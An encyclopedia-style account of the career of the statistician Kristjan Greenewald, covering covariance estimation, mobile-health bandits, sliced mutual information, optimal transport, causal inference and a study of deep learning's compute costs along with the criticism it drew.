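# Kristjan Greenewald: career and research in statistical machine learning

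## Education and career at Michigan, Harvard and IBM

Kristjan Greenewald is a researcher in statistical machine learning at IBM Research. The field studies how well a machine can learn from limited data and what one can prove about the result. Greenewald earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2017, held a postdoctoral fellowship in Harvard University's statistics department, and then joined the laboratory that IBM runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

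In May 2025, dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, listed 38 conference papers and nine journal articles by Greenewald, all with co-authors. The early ones deal mostly with radar, video and other sensor data. Greenewald then worked briefly on mobile health before writing theoretical papers with Ziv Goldfeld, Justin Solomon and others, and a 2020 study of computing power with Neil Thompson. Since about 2023, a growing share of the papers has been on language models.

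### The Michigan dissertation

Greenewald's doctoral advisers were Alfred Hero and Shuheng Zhou, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. They also co-chaired the committee for Greenewald's 2017 dissertation in electrical engineering, *High Dimensional Covariance Estimation for Spatio-Temporal Processes*.

Suppose 100 sensors each take a reading at 50 moments, so one recording holds 5,000 numbers. Their covariance matrix describes how they vary together. It is a table with a row and a column for each of the 5,000 variables. The entry for two variables is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relation. The diagonal holds each variable's variance. Because the table is symmetric, it has 5,000 × 5,001 / 2 = 12,502,500 free entries.

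Nobody knows those entries in advance, so they have to be computed from a sample of data using a rule called an estimator. The obvious estimator of a covariance multiplies the two variables' deviations from their averages in each recording, then averages the products over all the recordings. It works well when recordings far outnumber variables. With only 200 recordings of 5,000 variables, it produces a matrix that shows no variation in at least 4,801 of the 5,000 independent directions in which the data could vary. This is an artefact of the small sample, and it leaves the matrix without an inverse. Data are high-dimensional when each observation has so many variables that ordinary estimates become unreliable in this way. Methods that use the matrix are affected too. *Advanced Classification Methods for Large Spatial-Temporal Data* explains that linear discriminant analysis, a classical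 method for sorting observations into classes, becomes unusable.

Assuming some structure in the covariance matrix reduces the number of entries to estimate. A Kronecker product, written A ⊗ B, builds the large matrix from two small ones, here a 50 × 50 matrix A for time and a 100 × 100 matrix B for space. The covariance between one sensor at one moment and another sensor at another moment is A's entry for the two moments times B's entry for the two sensors. If A has 0.5 for the pair of moments and B has 0.6 for the pair of sensors, the covariance is 0.3. The time matrix has 1,275 free entries and the space matrix 5,050, so 6,325 numbers replace 12.5 million. Strictly, only 6,324 are free, because doubling A and halving B leaves the product unchanged. Inversion also takes much less computation, because the inverse of the product is the product of the two small inverses.

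In return, one has to assume that the sensors covary in the same pattern at every time gap, and that covariance fades with time in the same way at every sensor. Anything that travels between sensors breaks this assumption. If a gust reaches one mast a minute before the next, the first mast's current reading predicts the second mast's reading a minute later better than it predicts the second mast's current reading. A single Kronecker product cannot reproduce this in steady conditions, because the time matrix applies the same multiplier to every pair of sensors, and that multiplier is never larger for a one-minute gap than for no gap.

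The dissertation loosens the assumption in two ways. Robust Kronecker PCA, which Greenewald developed with Hero, models the covariance as a sum of several Kronecker products plus a sparse correction, a matrix with few nonzero entries that accounts for covariances the products cannot fit. Three products would need about 19,000 entries in the sensor example, a tiny fraction of the full count. On a heavily thinned-out set of cell-cycle measurements, the robust version recovered the correct periodic rhythm.

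The tensor graphical lasso, or TeraLasso, models the inverse of the covariance matrix instead. For normally distributed data, a zero in the inverse means that two variables are independent once all the others are known, so the nonzero entries form a network of direct links. TeraLasso builds this network with a Kronecker sum, which links two points only if they differ along a single axis, in time or in space but not both. On a grid of 4 × 4 × 2 points, the sum gives 64 links, while the Kronecker product of the same axis networks gives 184.

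Greenewald compared TeraLasso with the single Kronecker product on brain recordings from dogs. The reference was an estimate computed from 100 samples without assuming Kronecker structure. TeraLasso's network resembled it, while the single Kronecker product produced many spurious links. Greenewald also built a seizure warning based on sudden changes in the TeraLasso network. Its area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for one dog and 0.81 for another. The settings came from a third dog, which guards against tuning to the test data, but two dogs are a very small test. The wind-speed results are easier to check against common sense. On a western grid of 200 sites, TeraLasso's network had almost no direct links across the Rocky Mountains.

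Radar was the most developed application. Radar for detecting moving targets must separate them from a strong ground echo. Space-time adaptive processing does this by estimating the covariance of the ground echo across antennas and pulses, then filtering the echo out. The estimate comes from training data, and any targets hidden in that data corrupt it. Greenewald simulated this by placing targets in 5% of the training cells, which made detection significantly worse with the unstructured filter but not with the Kronecker filters. On real images from the Gotcha radar dataset, the Kronecker filters also needed fewer training samples. For video, Greenewald and Hero applied Kronecker PCA in 2014 to "dismount classification" ("dismount" is the military term for a person on foot).

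This work continued after the doctorate, with Zhou and Greenewald publishing sharper convergence rates for TeraLasso in 2024. The GitHub account *kgreenewald* hosts MATLAB code for both methods.

### Harvard and the HeartSteps trials

The dissertation's last research chapter is about learning a measure of similarity that changes over time, and includes a test on Twitter data. Greenewald's next project, with the statistician Susan Murphy, was on phone apps that encourage healthy behaviour, where change over time was also the difficulty.

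The tool was the contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action, then observes the reward for that action only. In a walking app, the situation might be the time of day and the weather, the action might be to send a prompt or not, and the reward might be the number of steps that follow. Many such algorithms fit one linear formula to the whole reward. This works poorly for step counts, because how much a person walks depends on work, illness, holidays and many other things the app cannot measure.

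In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017), Greenewald, Ambuj Tewari, Murphy and Predrag Klasnja split the reward into a baseline and a treatment effect. The baseline is what the person would do without a prompt, and it may change in complicated ways. The treatment effect is the difference that a prompt makes. The team used a simple linear model for this effect, which is all the algorithm needs to know to choose well.

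It isolates the effect by randomising. Say the app sends a prompt with probability π. Write A = 1 for a prompt, A = 0 for silence, and R for the reward. The algorithm then learns from a pseudo-reward instead of from R itself, which one can write as

(A − π) × R / (π × (1 − π)).

If π = 0.5 and a person would walk 1,000 steps without a prompt and 1,200 with one, the pseudo-reward is 2,400 when the app sends a prompt and −2,000 when it doesn't. The average is 200, which is the effect of the prompt. On a busier day, with a baseline of 3,000 steps and the same effect, the two values are 6,400 and −6,000, and the average is again 200. The baseline cancels out, so it doesn't have to be modeled. The team proved bounds on regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) that scale as well as earlier bounds for linear bandits, even when the baseline is complicated.

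The method's main weakness is that it has to find a small effect in highly variable data. In this example, the effect is 200 while the values swing by thousands, and the swings grow with the baseline the algorithm ignores. *RoME* (2023) proposes a successor and attributes the 2017 algorithm's slow learning to this variation. It also criticizes the algorithm for treating each user separately and neglecting differences in how people respond. The successor models the baseline and shares information across users.

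Another limitation is the assumption, noted in *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020), that a prompt's effect depends only on the current situation. Someone who has had ten prompts this week may well ignore the eleventh. The 2017 paper acknowledges that contextual bandits do not account for how an action affects later circumstances.

This is a practical worry for HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that uses the app as its case study, prompting people too often can burden them until they stop responding. Peng Liao, Greenewald, Klasnja and Murphy designed the algorithm for the app's second trial and described it in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019).

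The first trial followed 37 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days. The team used its data to pick the variables that predict later step counts and to set the algorithm's prior, its starting assumption about how well suggestions work. They also used the data in a simulator on which they could evaluate the algorithm. The second trial ran for 90 days per person and enrolled people with systolic blood pressure of 120–130, which the paper calls the stage 1 hypertension range. Each participant got a Fitbit tracker and the phone app. At each decision time, the algorithm chose whether to send a suggestion, adjusting its choices as data came in.

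The trial was still running when the paper appeared, so the team could offer only an initial assessment. The paper is good evidence that such an algorithm can run in a real clinical trial, but not that personalised prompts made people fitter over 90 days, let alone lowered their blood pressure. HeartSteps has since gone through four deployments, and changes in the participants, technology and content of the suggestions make the results hard to compare.

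### IBM and the joint laboratory with MIT

Greenewald had probably joined IBM by October 2018, when his first paper with IBM co-authors appeared. It was a study of information flow in neural networks, with Goldfeld as first author. IBM and MIT had announced their joint laboratory, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, in September 2017.

The lab funds joint projects by MIT faculty and IBM researchers. David Cox, its IBM director, attributes its success to a ten-year commitment and to IBM's decision to place its own scientists on campus, where students can drop in. "If you just throw money over the wall, it's not going to work," Cox says in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. Cox is not a neutral judge, but Greenewald's record fits the description, since Greenewald's co-authors include both IBM colleagues and MIT professors such as Solomon, Caroline Uhler and Gregory Wornell.

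According to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's page *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, the lab's first phase funded over 210 projects, with more than 150 MIT faculty members and 200 IBM researchers. The page lists over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, 61 patent disclosures, and 54 innovations that the lab's industry members put to use. Another of the lab's pages, *Inside the lab*, lists over 1,600 articles. These totals measure the lab's volume of work and don't show how much any one researcher contributed.

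Some of the research goes into IBM's products. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes improvements to Granite, IBM's family of open-source language models, and to its watsonx business software. Cox recalls the early years as more speculative and says that the rise of large language models changed what the lab works on. Greenewald's papers also shifted toward these models. In *Activated LoRA* (2025), for instance, Greenewald, Luis Lastras and seven other IBM researchers, including Cox, worked on making it more efficient to switch a language model between specialised skills mid-conversation.

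On 29 April 2026 IBM and MIT relaunched the partnership as the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (Sazinsky, 2026) reproduces their joint announcement. The new lab works on quantum computing as well as artificial intelligence. Cox and Aude Oliva of MIT co-direct it, and it has separate leads for AI, algorithms and quantum computing (MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, *Who we are*).

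An undated staff list, IBM Research's *People*, gives Greenewald's job title as "Senior Research Scientist and Manager, Statistical Methods for Large Language Models".

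## Theorems on information, optimal transport and causation

Like the dissertation, Greenewald's theoretical papers at IBM start from the difficulty that high-dimensional data require more samples than are available. The dissertation dealt with this by assuming Kronecker structure in the covariance matrix. The papers with Ziv Goldfeld of Cornell University mostly replace the quantity of interest with a related one that is easier to estimate. The replacement always loses something, and much of the papers' interest is in how much is lost.

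### Information flow in neural networks

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. Roll a fair die, call the result X, and let Y record only whether it is odd or even. The roll has six equally likely outcomes, which amounts to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Learning Y narrows them to three, or 1.58 bits. The mutual information is the difference, one bit. In general

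I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after learning Y. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked the mutual information between a neural network's input X and the output T of a hidden layer. They reported a long decline during training, which they called compression. Tishby's information bottleneck theory linked this decline to the network's success on new data.

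*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true mutual information could not have declined. The network was deterministic, and its tanh activation function never maps two different numbers to the same one, so for almost any weights a layer's output identifies the input. I(X;T) is therefore log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training when there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, and infinite when the inputs are continuous.

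The earlier studies had divided each neuron's range into bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. Outputs of 0.501 and 0.502 could fall into the same bin and count as identical, even though they distinguish two different inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards the constant.

To fix this, they added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output. Outputs closer together than the noise are then hard to distinguish, so the mutual information depends on the weights. The result is informative about ordinary networks only if the noise is small. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5.

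The team also proved a bound on the error in estimating the new quantity. For layers with bounded outputs and any input distribution, the expected error is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of samples. The constant grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. In one experiment, the theorem required four billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The team used four million after finding that more made no difference, so the published curves rely more on that check than on the theorem.

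A single tanh neuron illustrates what causes compression. Suppose it receives four equally common inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and has to separate 3 from the others. Its weight starts at zero, so all four outputs are the same and carry no information about the input. Training first spreads the outputs out, and the information rises towards a maximum of two bits. As the weight grows, tanh pushes the first three outputs together near one end of its range. Once noise makes those three indistinguishable, only 0.81 bits remain.

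The same thing happened in the small network from the 2017 study. With slight noise, information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell from about epoch 80 as inputs of the same class clustered. Deterministic networks also cluster their inputs, and the binned measure had been tracking this clustering.

The team then trained the network with a constraint on the weights that kept most neurons' outputs away from the ends of their range. Compression almost disappeared, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the loss on test data began to rise while two layers were still compressing. This is good evidence that a network can generalise without compressing, though it comes from one small architecture. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude only that compression and generalisation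 "may not be causally related", and do not settle whether clustering itself helps.

### Sliced mutual information

Adding noise suits a network, where the experimenter controls every neuron, but most data do not come with a known noise source. Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, proposed a measure for the general case. Choose a random direction θ in the space of X and, independently, a random direction φ in the space of Y. Project each variable onto its direction, which turns it into a single number, and compute the mutual information of the two numbers. Sliced mutual information is the average over all directions:

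SI(X;Y) = average over θ and φ of I(θ·X; φ·Y).

Like mutual information, sliced mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. This property depends on projecting X and Y onto separate directions. For example, if X is a pair of independent standard normal variables and Y is X rotated by 90 degrees, then X completely determines Y, but their projections onto any shared direction are independent. A measure that projected both onto the same direction would therefore be zero despite the dependence.

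Sliced mutual information is easier to estimate than mutual information in high dimensions. The error of standard estimators of mutual information shrinks as n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is large, where n is the number of samples. For sliced mutual information, Goldfeld and Greenewald proved an error of order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of random directions. The theorem assumes smooth densities and a limit on the information in any one pair of projections, and the constants can still depend on the dimension.

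Projection discards information, so the sliced measure never exceeds mutual information, and the gap can be infinite. Unlike mutual information, the sliced measure can increase when one of the variables is processed, for instance by shrinking an irrelevant coordinate that was blurring the projections. Goldfeld and Greenewald see this as an advantage because it lets one search for the processing that makes useful information easiest to extract. They tried this on pairs of MNIST images, both zeros or both ones, which share at most one bit of information. A random linear transformation gave 0.075 bits of sliced information, and an optimised one gave 0.680. On unrelated pairs, optimisation reached only 0.029 bits, so the gain was not just overfitting.

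Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) have since made a serious critique of the measure in *Curse of Slicing*. They consider two normal vectors, X and Y, with d coordinates each, where each coordinate of X has correlation ρ with its counterpart in Y. With d = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the mutual information is 8.3 nats, but the sliced version stays below about 0.06 nats however close ρ comes to 1. This ceiling falls roughly as 1/d, because in many dimensions two randomly chosen directions almost always pick out unrelated parts of X and Y. Copying one coordinate over all the others raises the sliced measure, although it destroys most of the information. Semenenko and colleagues call this a bias towards redundancy and warn that a system trained to maximise the measure may collapse into repeating itself.

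Goldfeld and Greenewald said in 2021 that the measure is not a proxy for mutual information, and found that slicing helps little when the dependence is spread over many separate coordinates. This answers the complaint about low values but not the one about training, because they also suggested that the measure would suit representation learning, where a network learns useful features by maximising information.

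Later variants keep more of the data. In *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (2022), Goldfeld, Greenewald, Theshani Nuradha and Galen Reeves projected onto k dimensions instead of one. Greenewald, Goldfeld and Dor Tsur also worked on a version that uses the most informative projections instead of the average. Semenenko and colleagues show that the k-dimensional average still decays towards zero in the normal example. For normal data, the maximising version depends only on the k strongest correlations.

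### Optimal transport and Gaussian smoothing

Optimal transport measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least cost of moving one onto the other. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand weighing one unit. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance that the sand has to travel:

W₁(P,Q) = the minimum of E‖X − Y‖,

taken over all ways of pairing a point X drawn from P with a point Y drawn from Q. If half the sand is already in place and the other half has to move three metres, the distance is 1.5 metres.

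In practice one has n samples from P, and their empirical distribution puts a weight of 1/n on each. The distance between this distribution and P depends on the number of dimensions, d. Suppose P is spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length one. Each sample represents a region of volume about 1/n, and a small cube of that volume has sides of length n^(−1/d), so most of the probability mass must travel a distance of that order. This is the best possible rate in general for three or more dimensions.

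In ten dimensions the error shrinks as n^(−1/10), where n is the number of samples. Halving it therefore takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, for example about a million samples instead of a thousand.

Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, blur both the sample's distribution and the true distribution with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ before comparing them. The noise spreads each sample point into a round cloud. At any location, the density of the blurred sample is an average of n independent contributions, and the error of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2). They proved that the Wasserstein distance between the two blurred distributions also shrinks at this rate in every dimension, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

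The theorem assumes that P is subgaussian with some constant K, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier in any direction than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation K. The bound is

σ √(2d) × (1/√2 + K/σ)^(d/2 + 1) × e^(3d/16) / √n.

The exponent of n no longer depends on the number of dimensions, d, but the constant grows exponentially with d. With d = 10 and σ = K, the bound is about 720K/√n. With σ at a tenth of K, it is about 4.4 million K/√n. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may be far smaller, but they show how much the bound weakens when little noise is used. Using a lot of noise also has a drawback, because blurring hides differences finer than σ. Blurring moves a distribution by at most σ√d, so the smoothed distance is close to the original only when σ is small, which is where the bound is weakest.

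The team lists several open questions, including whether the constant for the Wasserstein distance must grow exponentially. They proved that the number of samples must grow exponentially for the related task of estimating the entropy of a blurred variable. This task underlies the noisy-network study, where a layer's output is an unknown variable plus known noise.

The rate also depends on how one measures distance. If the cost is the square of the distance moved, the minimum cost shrinks as 1/n when K is below σ/2, but with less noise it shrinks more slowly for some distributions. Goldfeld and Greenewald returned to the smoothed distance in *Gaussian-Smooth Optimal Transport* (2020), and with Kengo Kato they studied its use in training generative models.

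Greenewald has worked with Justin Solomon on computing and applying optimal transport. Their joint papers listed in dblp include one on improving approximate transport distances (2021), one on *k*-variance, a version of variance that takes clusters into account (2022), and one on *k*-mixup, which uses transport to regularise the training of neural networks (2023). A 2024 paper with Solomon, Kimia Nadjahi and Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson uses slicing to bound how well neural networks generalise. Greenewald and IBM colleagues have also applied optimal transport to training language models on preferences.

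### Inferring the direction of cause

Greenewald worked with Murat Kocaoglu, Dmitriy Katz and Spencer Compton on how to tell which of two categorical variables causes the other, given that one does. The variables might be occupation and region in a survey. Even perfect knowledge of their joint distribution cannot settle the question without further assumptions, because a model in either direction can reproduce it.

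In *Entropic Causal Inference*, Compton, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2021) choose the causal direction that needs the simpler source of randomness. If X causes Y, then Y = f(X, E), where E is independent of X and stands for everything else that affects Y. The method finds the lowest-entropy E that would explain the data, does the same for a model in which Y causes X, and picks the direction with the lower entropy. In the die example, the roll determines whether the result is odd or even, so the forward model needs no extra randomness. In the backward model, knowing whether the result is odd or even leaves three possible faces, so choosing among them takes 1.58 bits.

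The main theorem concerns variables with n possible values each. It assumes that

- the entropy of E stays constant as n grows;
- a fixed share of X's values have probabilities not too far from 1/n;
- nature picked f uniformly at random from all possible functions;
- no hidden common cause or selection bias affects the data.

Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, any model in the wrong direction needs entropy of at least about log log n. For large enough n, this exceeds the entropy of E, so the method picks the right direction. The result proves a variant of a conjecture that Kocaoglu and others published in 2017. Their conjecture allowed far more randomness. The guarantee can require a very large n because the bound grows slowly, with log₂ log₂ n only 4.3 for a million values.

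Simulations were more encouraging. With 40 values per variable, the method was almost always right until the entropy of E reached about 80% of log n. A cruder rule, which names the variable with the higher entropy as the cause, failed well below that level. The method also needed far fewer samples than the theoretical requirement of order n⁸, ignoring logarithms.

The method did less well on real data. Compton and colleagues tested it on the Tübingen pairs, a benchmark of paired variables whose causal direction is known. Most of the variables are continuous, so the team had to sort their values into bins first. With ten bins, accuracy was 84.6% on the 13 pairs that best fitted the low-randomness assumption, but 56.5% on all 85, little better than chance. The team read the higher accuracy on better-fitting pairs as support for the assumption, but 13 pairs are too few to be strong evidence.

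The low-randomness assumption can also fail outright, and the paper gives an example from Dominik Janzing. A ball rolls from position X towards a place where a wall may or may not appear, and Y is its position some time later. X causes Y, but a model predicting Y from X needs extra randomness to account for the wall. In reverse, Y is enough to work out whether the wall was there, and hence where the ball started, so the backward model needs no extra randomness and the method would wrongly infer that Y causes X.

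Compton and colleagues accept this and say that users should judge the assumption case by case. Their simulations partly address the concern about hidden common causes, since a weak one did about as much damage as the same amount of ordinary randomness. The random choice of f is harder to defend, because real mechanisms are not chosen at random. They reply that the analysis could use a different prior, though the calculations would be more tedious.

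### Choosing experiments on causal trees

An experiment can show the direction of causation directly, but experiments are expensive. In *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees*, Greenewald, Katz and colleagues (2019) study how to learn a causal network from as few experiments as possible. They assume unlimited observational data, no hidden common causes, and links that form a tree, with no loops and at most one direct cause per variable. Observation then reveals which variables are linked, but not the direction of each link. Every link points away from a single root, so finding the root determines every direction.

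To test a variable, the experimenter sets its value and observes its neighbours, which respond if the variable causes them. If one neighbour does not respond, the root lies in that neighbour's branch. If all respond, the variable is the root. The algorithm always tests a central node, one whose removal leaves no branch with more than half of the remaining probability. Each experiment therefore rules out at least half of the possibilities, and ten are enough for 1,000 variables. If every variable is equally likely to be the root and each experiment yields a clear answer, the algorithm needs on average at most twice as many experiments as the best possible strategy.

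A natural alternative is to choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty most. The team built a tree on which this strategy does very badly, with K hubs that each have an enormous number of leaves. Testing a hub has a high expected information gain because a lucky choice identifies the root at once, so the strategy tests the hubs one by one. With 64 hubs, it needs at least 32 experiments on average, while a search from the middle of the tree needs at most seven.

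When experiments are noisy, the number of samples required grows with the logarithm of the number of variables and with 1/ε², where ε is a lower limit on how strongly each cause affects its direct effects. In a published review of *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* (2019), a NeurIPS reviewer objected that the algorithm ignores differences in the strength of causal links and may waste samples on a central node whose links are all weak.

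The reviewers objected mainly to the assumption of a tree. One called it "quite stringent" and saw little practical impact, but still recommended weak acceptance. Another pointed out that in a random directed tree, observation alone usually reveals most of the arrows, so large undirected pieces would rarely arise. Greenewald and colleagues defend the assumption in two ways in the published paper. First, undirected pieces are always trees when the variables fall into two groups with links only between them, as with genes and the proteins they produce, which in turn regulate the genes. Second, in the general case the pieces are trees of cliques (groups of variables that are all linked to one another), so the tree is a first step towards that case. The paper tests the algorithm only on simulated trees, which leaves the first defence unproven in practice. The second has more support, because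 in 2020 Greenewald, Katz, Kocaoglu and three others published a method for general causal graphs based on trees of cliques.

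## The 2020 study with Neil Thompson of computing power and deep learning

Greenewald's theorems mostly concern how much data a method needs, but *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) is about compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model. Its evidence comes from other people's published results. Greenewald wrote it with Neil Thompson of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), Keeheon Lee of Yonsei University in Seoul and Gabriel Manso of the University of Brasília. They argue that progress in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, has relied on steep increases in compute, and that continuing in the same way will soon cost too much.

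Thompson is the first and corresponding author, and MIT CSAIL's summary for a general audience, *The computational limits of deep learning*, describes the project as led by MIT researchers. The statistical theory is close to Greenewald's other work, but the paper doesn't credit any part of it to a particular author.

The preprint appeared in July 2020. The same four researchers wrote a magazine version for *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2021 and replaced the preprint with a heavily revised version in July 2022. The revision has more data and different exponents, and it lowers the best-known cost forecast by a factor of 100.

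### Why compute should grow steeply with accuracy

Neural networks often have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. Noisy Student, the leading image classifier in 2020, had 480 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Classical statistics predicts that such a model will memorise the noise in its data. In practice the usual training method tends to avoid this, and the spare parameters make the model flexible.

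Thompson and colleagues derive how much computation this flexibility requires. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, n, so it grows as n² if the parameters have to grow in proportion to the examples. Statistical error falls at best as 1/√n, so dividing it by k takes at least k² times as many examples and k⁴ times as much computation. Halving the error takes at least four times the examples and four times the parameters, and therefore 16 times the computation. A tenfold improvement takes at least 10,000 times the computation.

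The team fairly calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is a lower bound only where both assumptions hold. The 1/√n rate is general, but error can fall faster in some classification problems with well-separated classes.

A simulation in the first version shows the trade-off in linear regression, where the theory is better understood. Only ten of 1,000 candidate variables matter. To reach the same accuracy, a model given only those ten needs 15 observations, ordinary least squares on all 1,000 needs 1,500, and the lasso, a method that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, needs 175. Assuming that few variables matter reduces the data needed, much as Kronecker structure did in the dissertation, but it reduces computation much less because the computer still has to process all 1,000 variables. The team also tested a model given nine of the right variables and one wrong one.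 It improved quickly and then stopped, as low-compute models built on imperfect expert knowledge usually do.

### The published results

To see how compute had grown in practice, the team gathered 1,058 papers, mostly preprints, on five tasks with standard benchmarks. They read the papers by hand and checked the results against a public database. Many papers gave no computational details, so the team used two measures of compute.

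The first measure of computing power is the number of operations in one pass through the network. Where a paper gave only the network's size, the team estimated the operations from models for which they knew both. The second measure, which they call hardware burden, multiplies the number of processors by their speed and by the training time. Two Nvidia 1080 Ti cards, each rated at 10,609 billion operations a second, would have a burden of about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations after running for five days. Hardware burden is less precise because processors rarely run at their rated speed.

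These gaps in reporting left few models to analyze. The main regression in the first version, on the image benchmark ImageNet, uses 51 models, and the regressions based on hardware burden use between 13 and 33 each.

The regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of compute. For ImageNet the slope was −0.11, so ten times the compute was associated with an error about 22% lower. Equivalently, compute grew as roughly the ninth power of the improvement (1/0.11 ≈ 9), so halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times the compute, compared with 16 times in the theory. The 95% confidence interval for this exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, and compute accounted for 43% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.43).

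The 2022 revision by Thompson and colleagues draws on 1,527 papers. With 80 ImageNet models, the exponent rose to 12.1 and R² to 0.71. Halving the error would then take about 4,400 times the compute. The five tasks can be compared only by hardware burden:

| Task and benchmark | 2020 exponent | 2020 R² (models) | 2022 exponent | 2022 R² (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | about 14 | 0.45 (13) | 10.8 | 0.70 (104) |
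| Locating objects in images (MS COCO) | about 50 | 0.29 (33) | 16.0 | 0.81 (20) |
| Answering questions on a text (SQuAD 1.1) | 7.7 | 0.68 (16) | 10.5 | 0.87 (12) |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | about 50 | 0.42 (13) | 37.2 | 0.43 (12) |
| English–French translation (WMT 2014) | about 50 | 0.52 (13) | no estimate | – |

The direction is the same throughout, and every exponent is well above four, but the sizes of the exponents are much less certain. An exponent of 50 comes from a slope of about −0.02, and a slope of −0.03 would have given 33. The estimate for object detection fell from about 50 to 16 in two years. For name-finding, the revision's confidence interval runs from 20 to 200, and the team calls that result preliminary. They dropped the translation estimate because compute varied too little between the models.

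### Correlation and cause

A regression across published results describes what better models had in common, but it can't isolate the effect of compute. Later models had better designs and often more data, and laboratories that could afford more processors could also afford more researchers. Studies that used a lot of compute without improving results are less likely to be published.

The team tried to separate out the effect of better algorithms by adding the year of publication, a crude proxy for them, to the regression. In both versions of the paper, three years of progress had about the same effect as ten times the compute. Adding the year left the slope for compute at −0.11 in the 2020 version. In the 2022 version the slope weakened from −0.082 to −0.065, so compute still mattered, but the year accounted for about a fifth of its apparent effect.

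Random errors in estimating compute are another problem, because they flatten the fitted line and so raise the exponent, which is one over the slope. Running the regression the other way, predicting compute from performance, gives a sense of the possible effect. The exponent is then R² divided by the slope, which for ImageNet in 2020 is 0.43/0.11, or 3.9. If the noise in both variables is random, the true exponent lies between the two results. For 2020 that range is 3.9 to 9, and the lower end is no worse than the theoretical minimum. For 2022 it is about 8.7 to 12, so the revision is much better evidence that practice fell short of the theory.

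A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers train a single design at several sizes and measure how the error changes. Such experiments had been published before 2020, and the first version of the paper drew its harshest criticism for omitting them.

### Gwern Branwen's criticism and the 2022 reply

The writer Gwern Branwen commented in July 2020 on *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Gwern found it "amazing" that the team had ignored the controlled experiments on scaling fixed architectures "in favor of grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". When a later commenter objected that the paper's tables list that research, Gwern replied that the tables belong to a revision made two years later. The first version's reference list supports Gwern's reply, since it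 contains neither *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) nor *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), both of which the revision discusses.

In the revision, Thompson and colleagues defend using results from the whole field because these include innovations by other researchers, which an experiment on one design misses. They also argue that many experiments measure scaling in the wrong direction, by shrinking a good model. This shows how fast the model gets worse, which may differ from how fast a larger one would get better. They give the hypothetical example of a model that becomes useless if it loses a single operation, which would appear on a graph to scale extremely well.

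Their real example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers with a reported exponent of 5.3. If that exponent held at larger sizes, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. Nobody had produced one, which the team takes as a strong hint that NASNet does not scale that well. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, since it may only mean that nobody had trained a NASNet that large. EfficientNet, a family that stays near the best performance at most sizes, supports their argument better. Its exponent was 12.3, against 12.2 for the field on the same measure.

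The reply justifies studying the field as a whole alongside experiments, but it doesn't resolve the question of causation. Gwern remained unimpressed but granted that the team now acknowledged the earlier research. By 2025 Thompson was himself running controlled scaling experiments.

### Forecasts of cost and emissions

The first version extends the fitted curves to error rates lower than any model had reached. The best ImageNet error in 2020 was 11.5%. By this projection, reaching 5% would take about 10²⁸ operations, $100 billion and 10¹⁰ pounds (4.5 million tonnes) of carbon dioxide. In the *Spectrum* article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues noted that recent trends pointed to a 5% error by 2025, and compared the emissions with New York City's monthly emissions.

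The forecast has compute growing 100,000-fold as error falls from 11.5% to 5%, a 2.3-fold improvement. This matches an exponent of 14, the hardware-burden estimate from 13 models, rather than the ninth power the article gives for image classification in practice. With the ninth power, compute would grow about 1,800-fold and the cost would be nearer $2 billion. The revision, which starts from a 9% error and uses an exponent of 10.8, gives 10²⁶ operations and a cost of about $1 billion.

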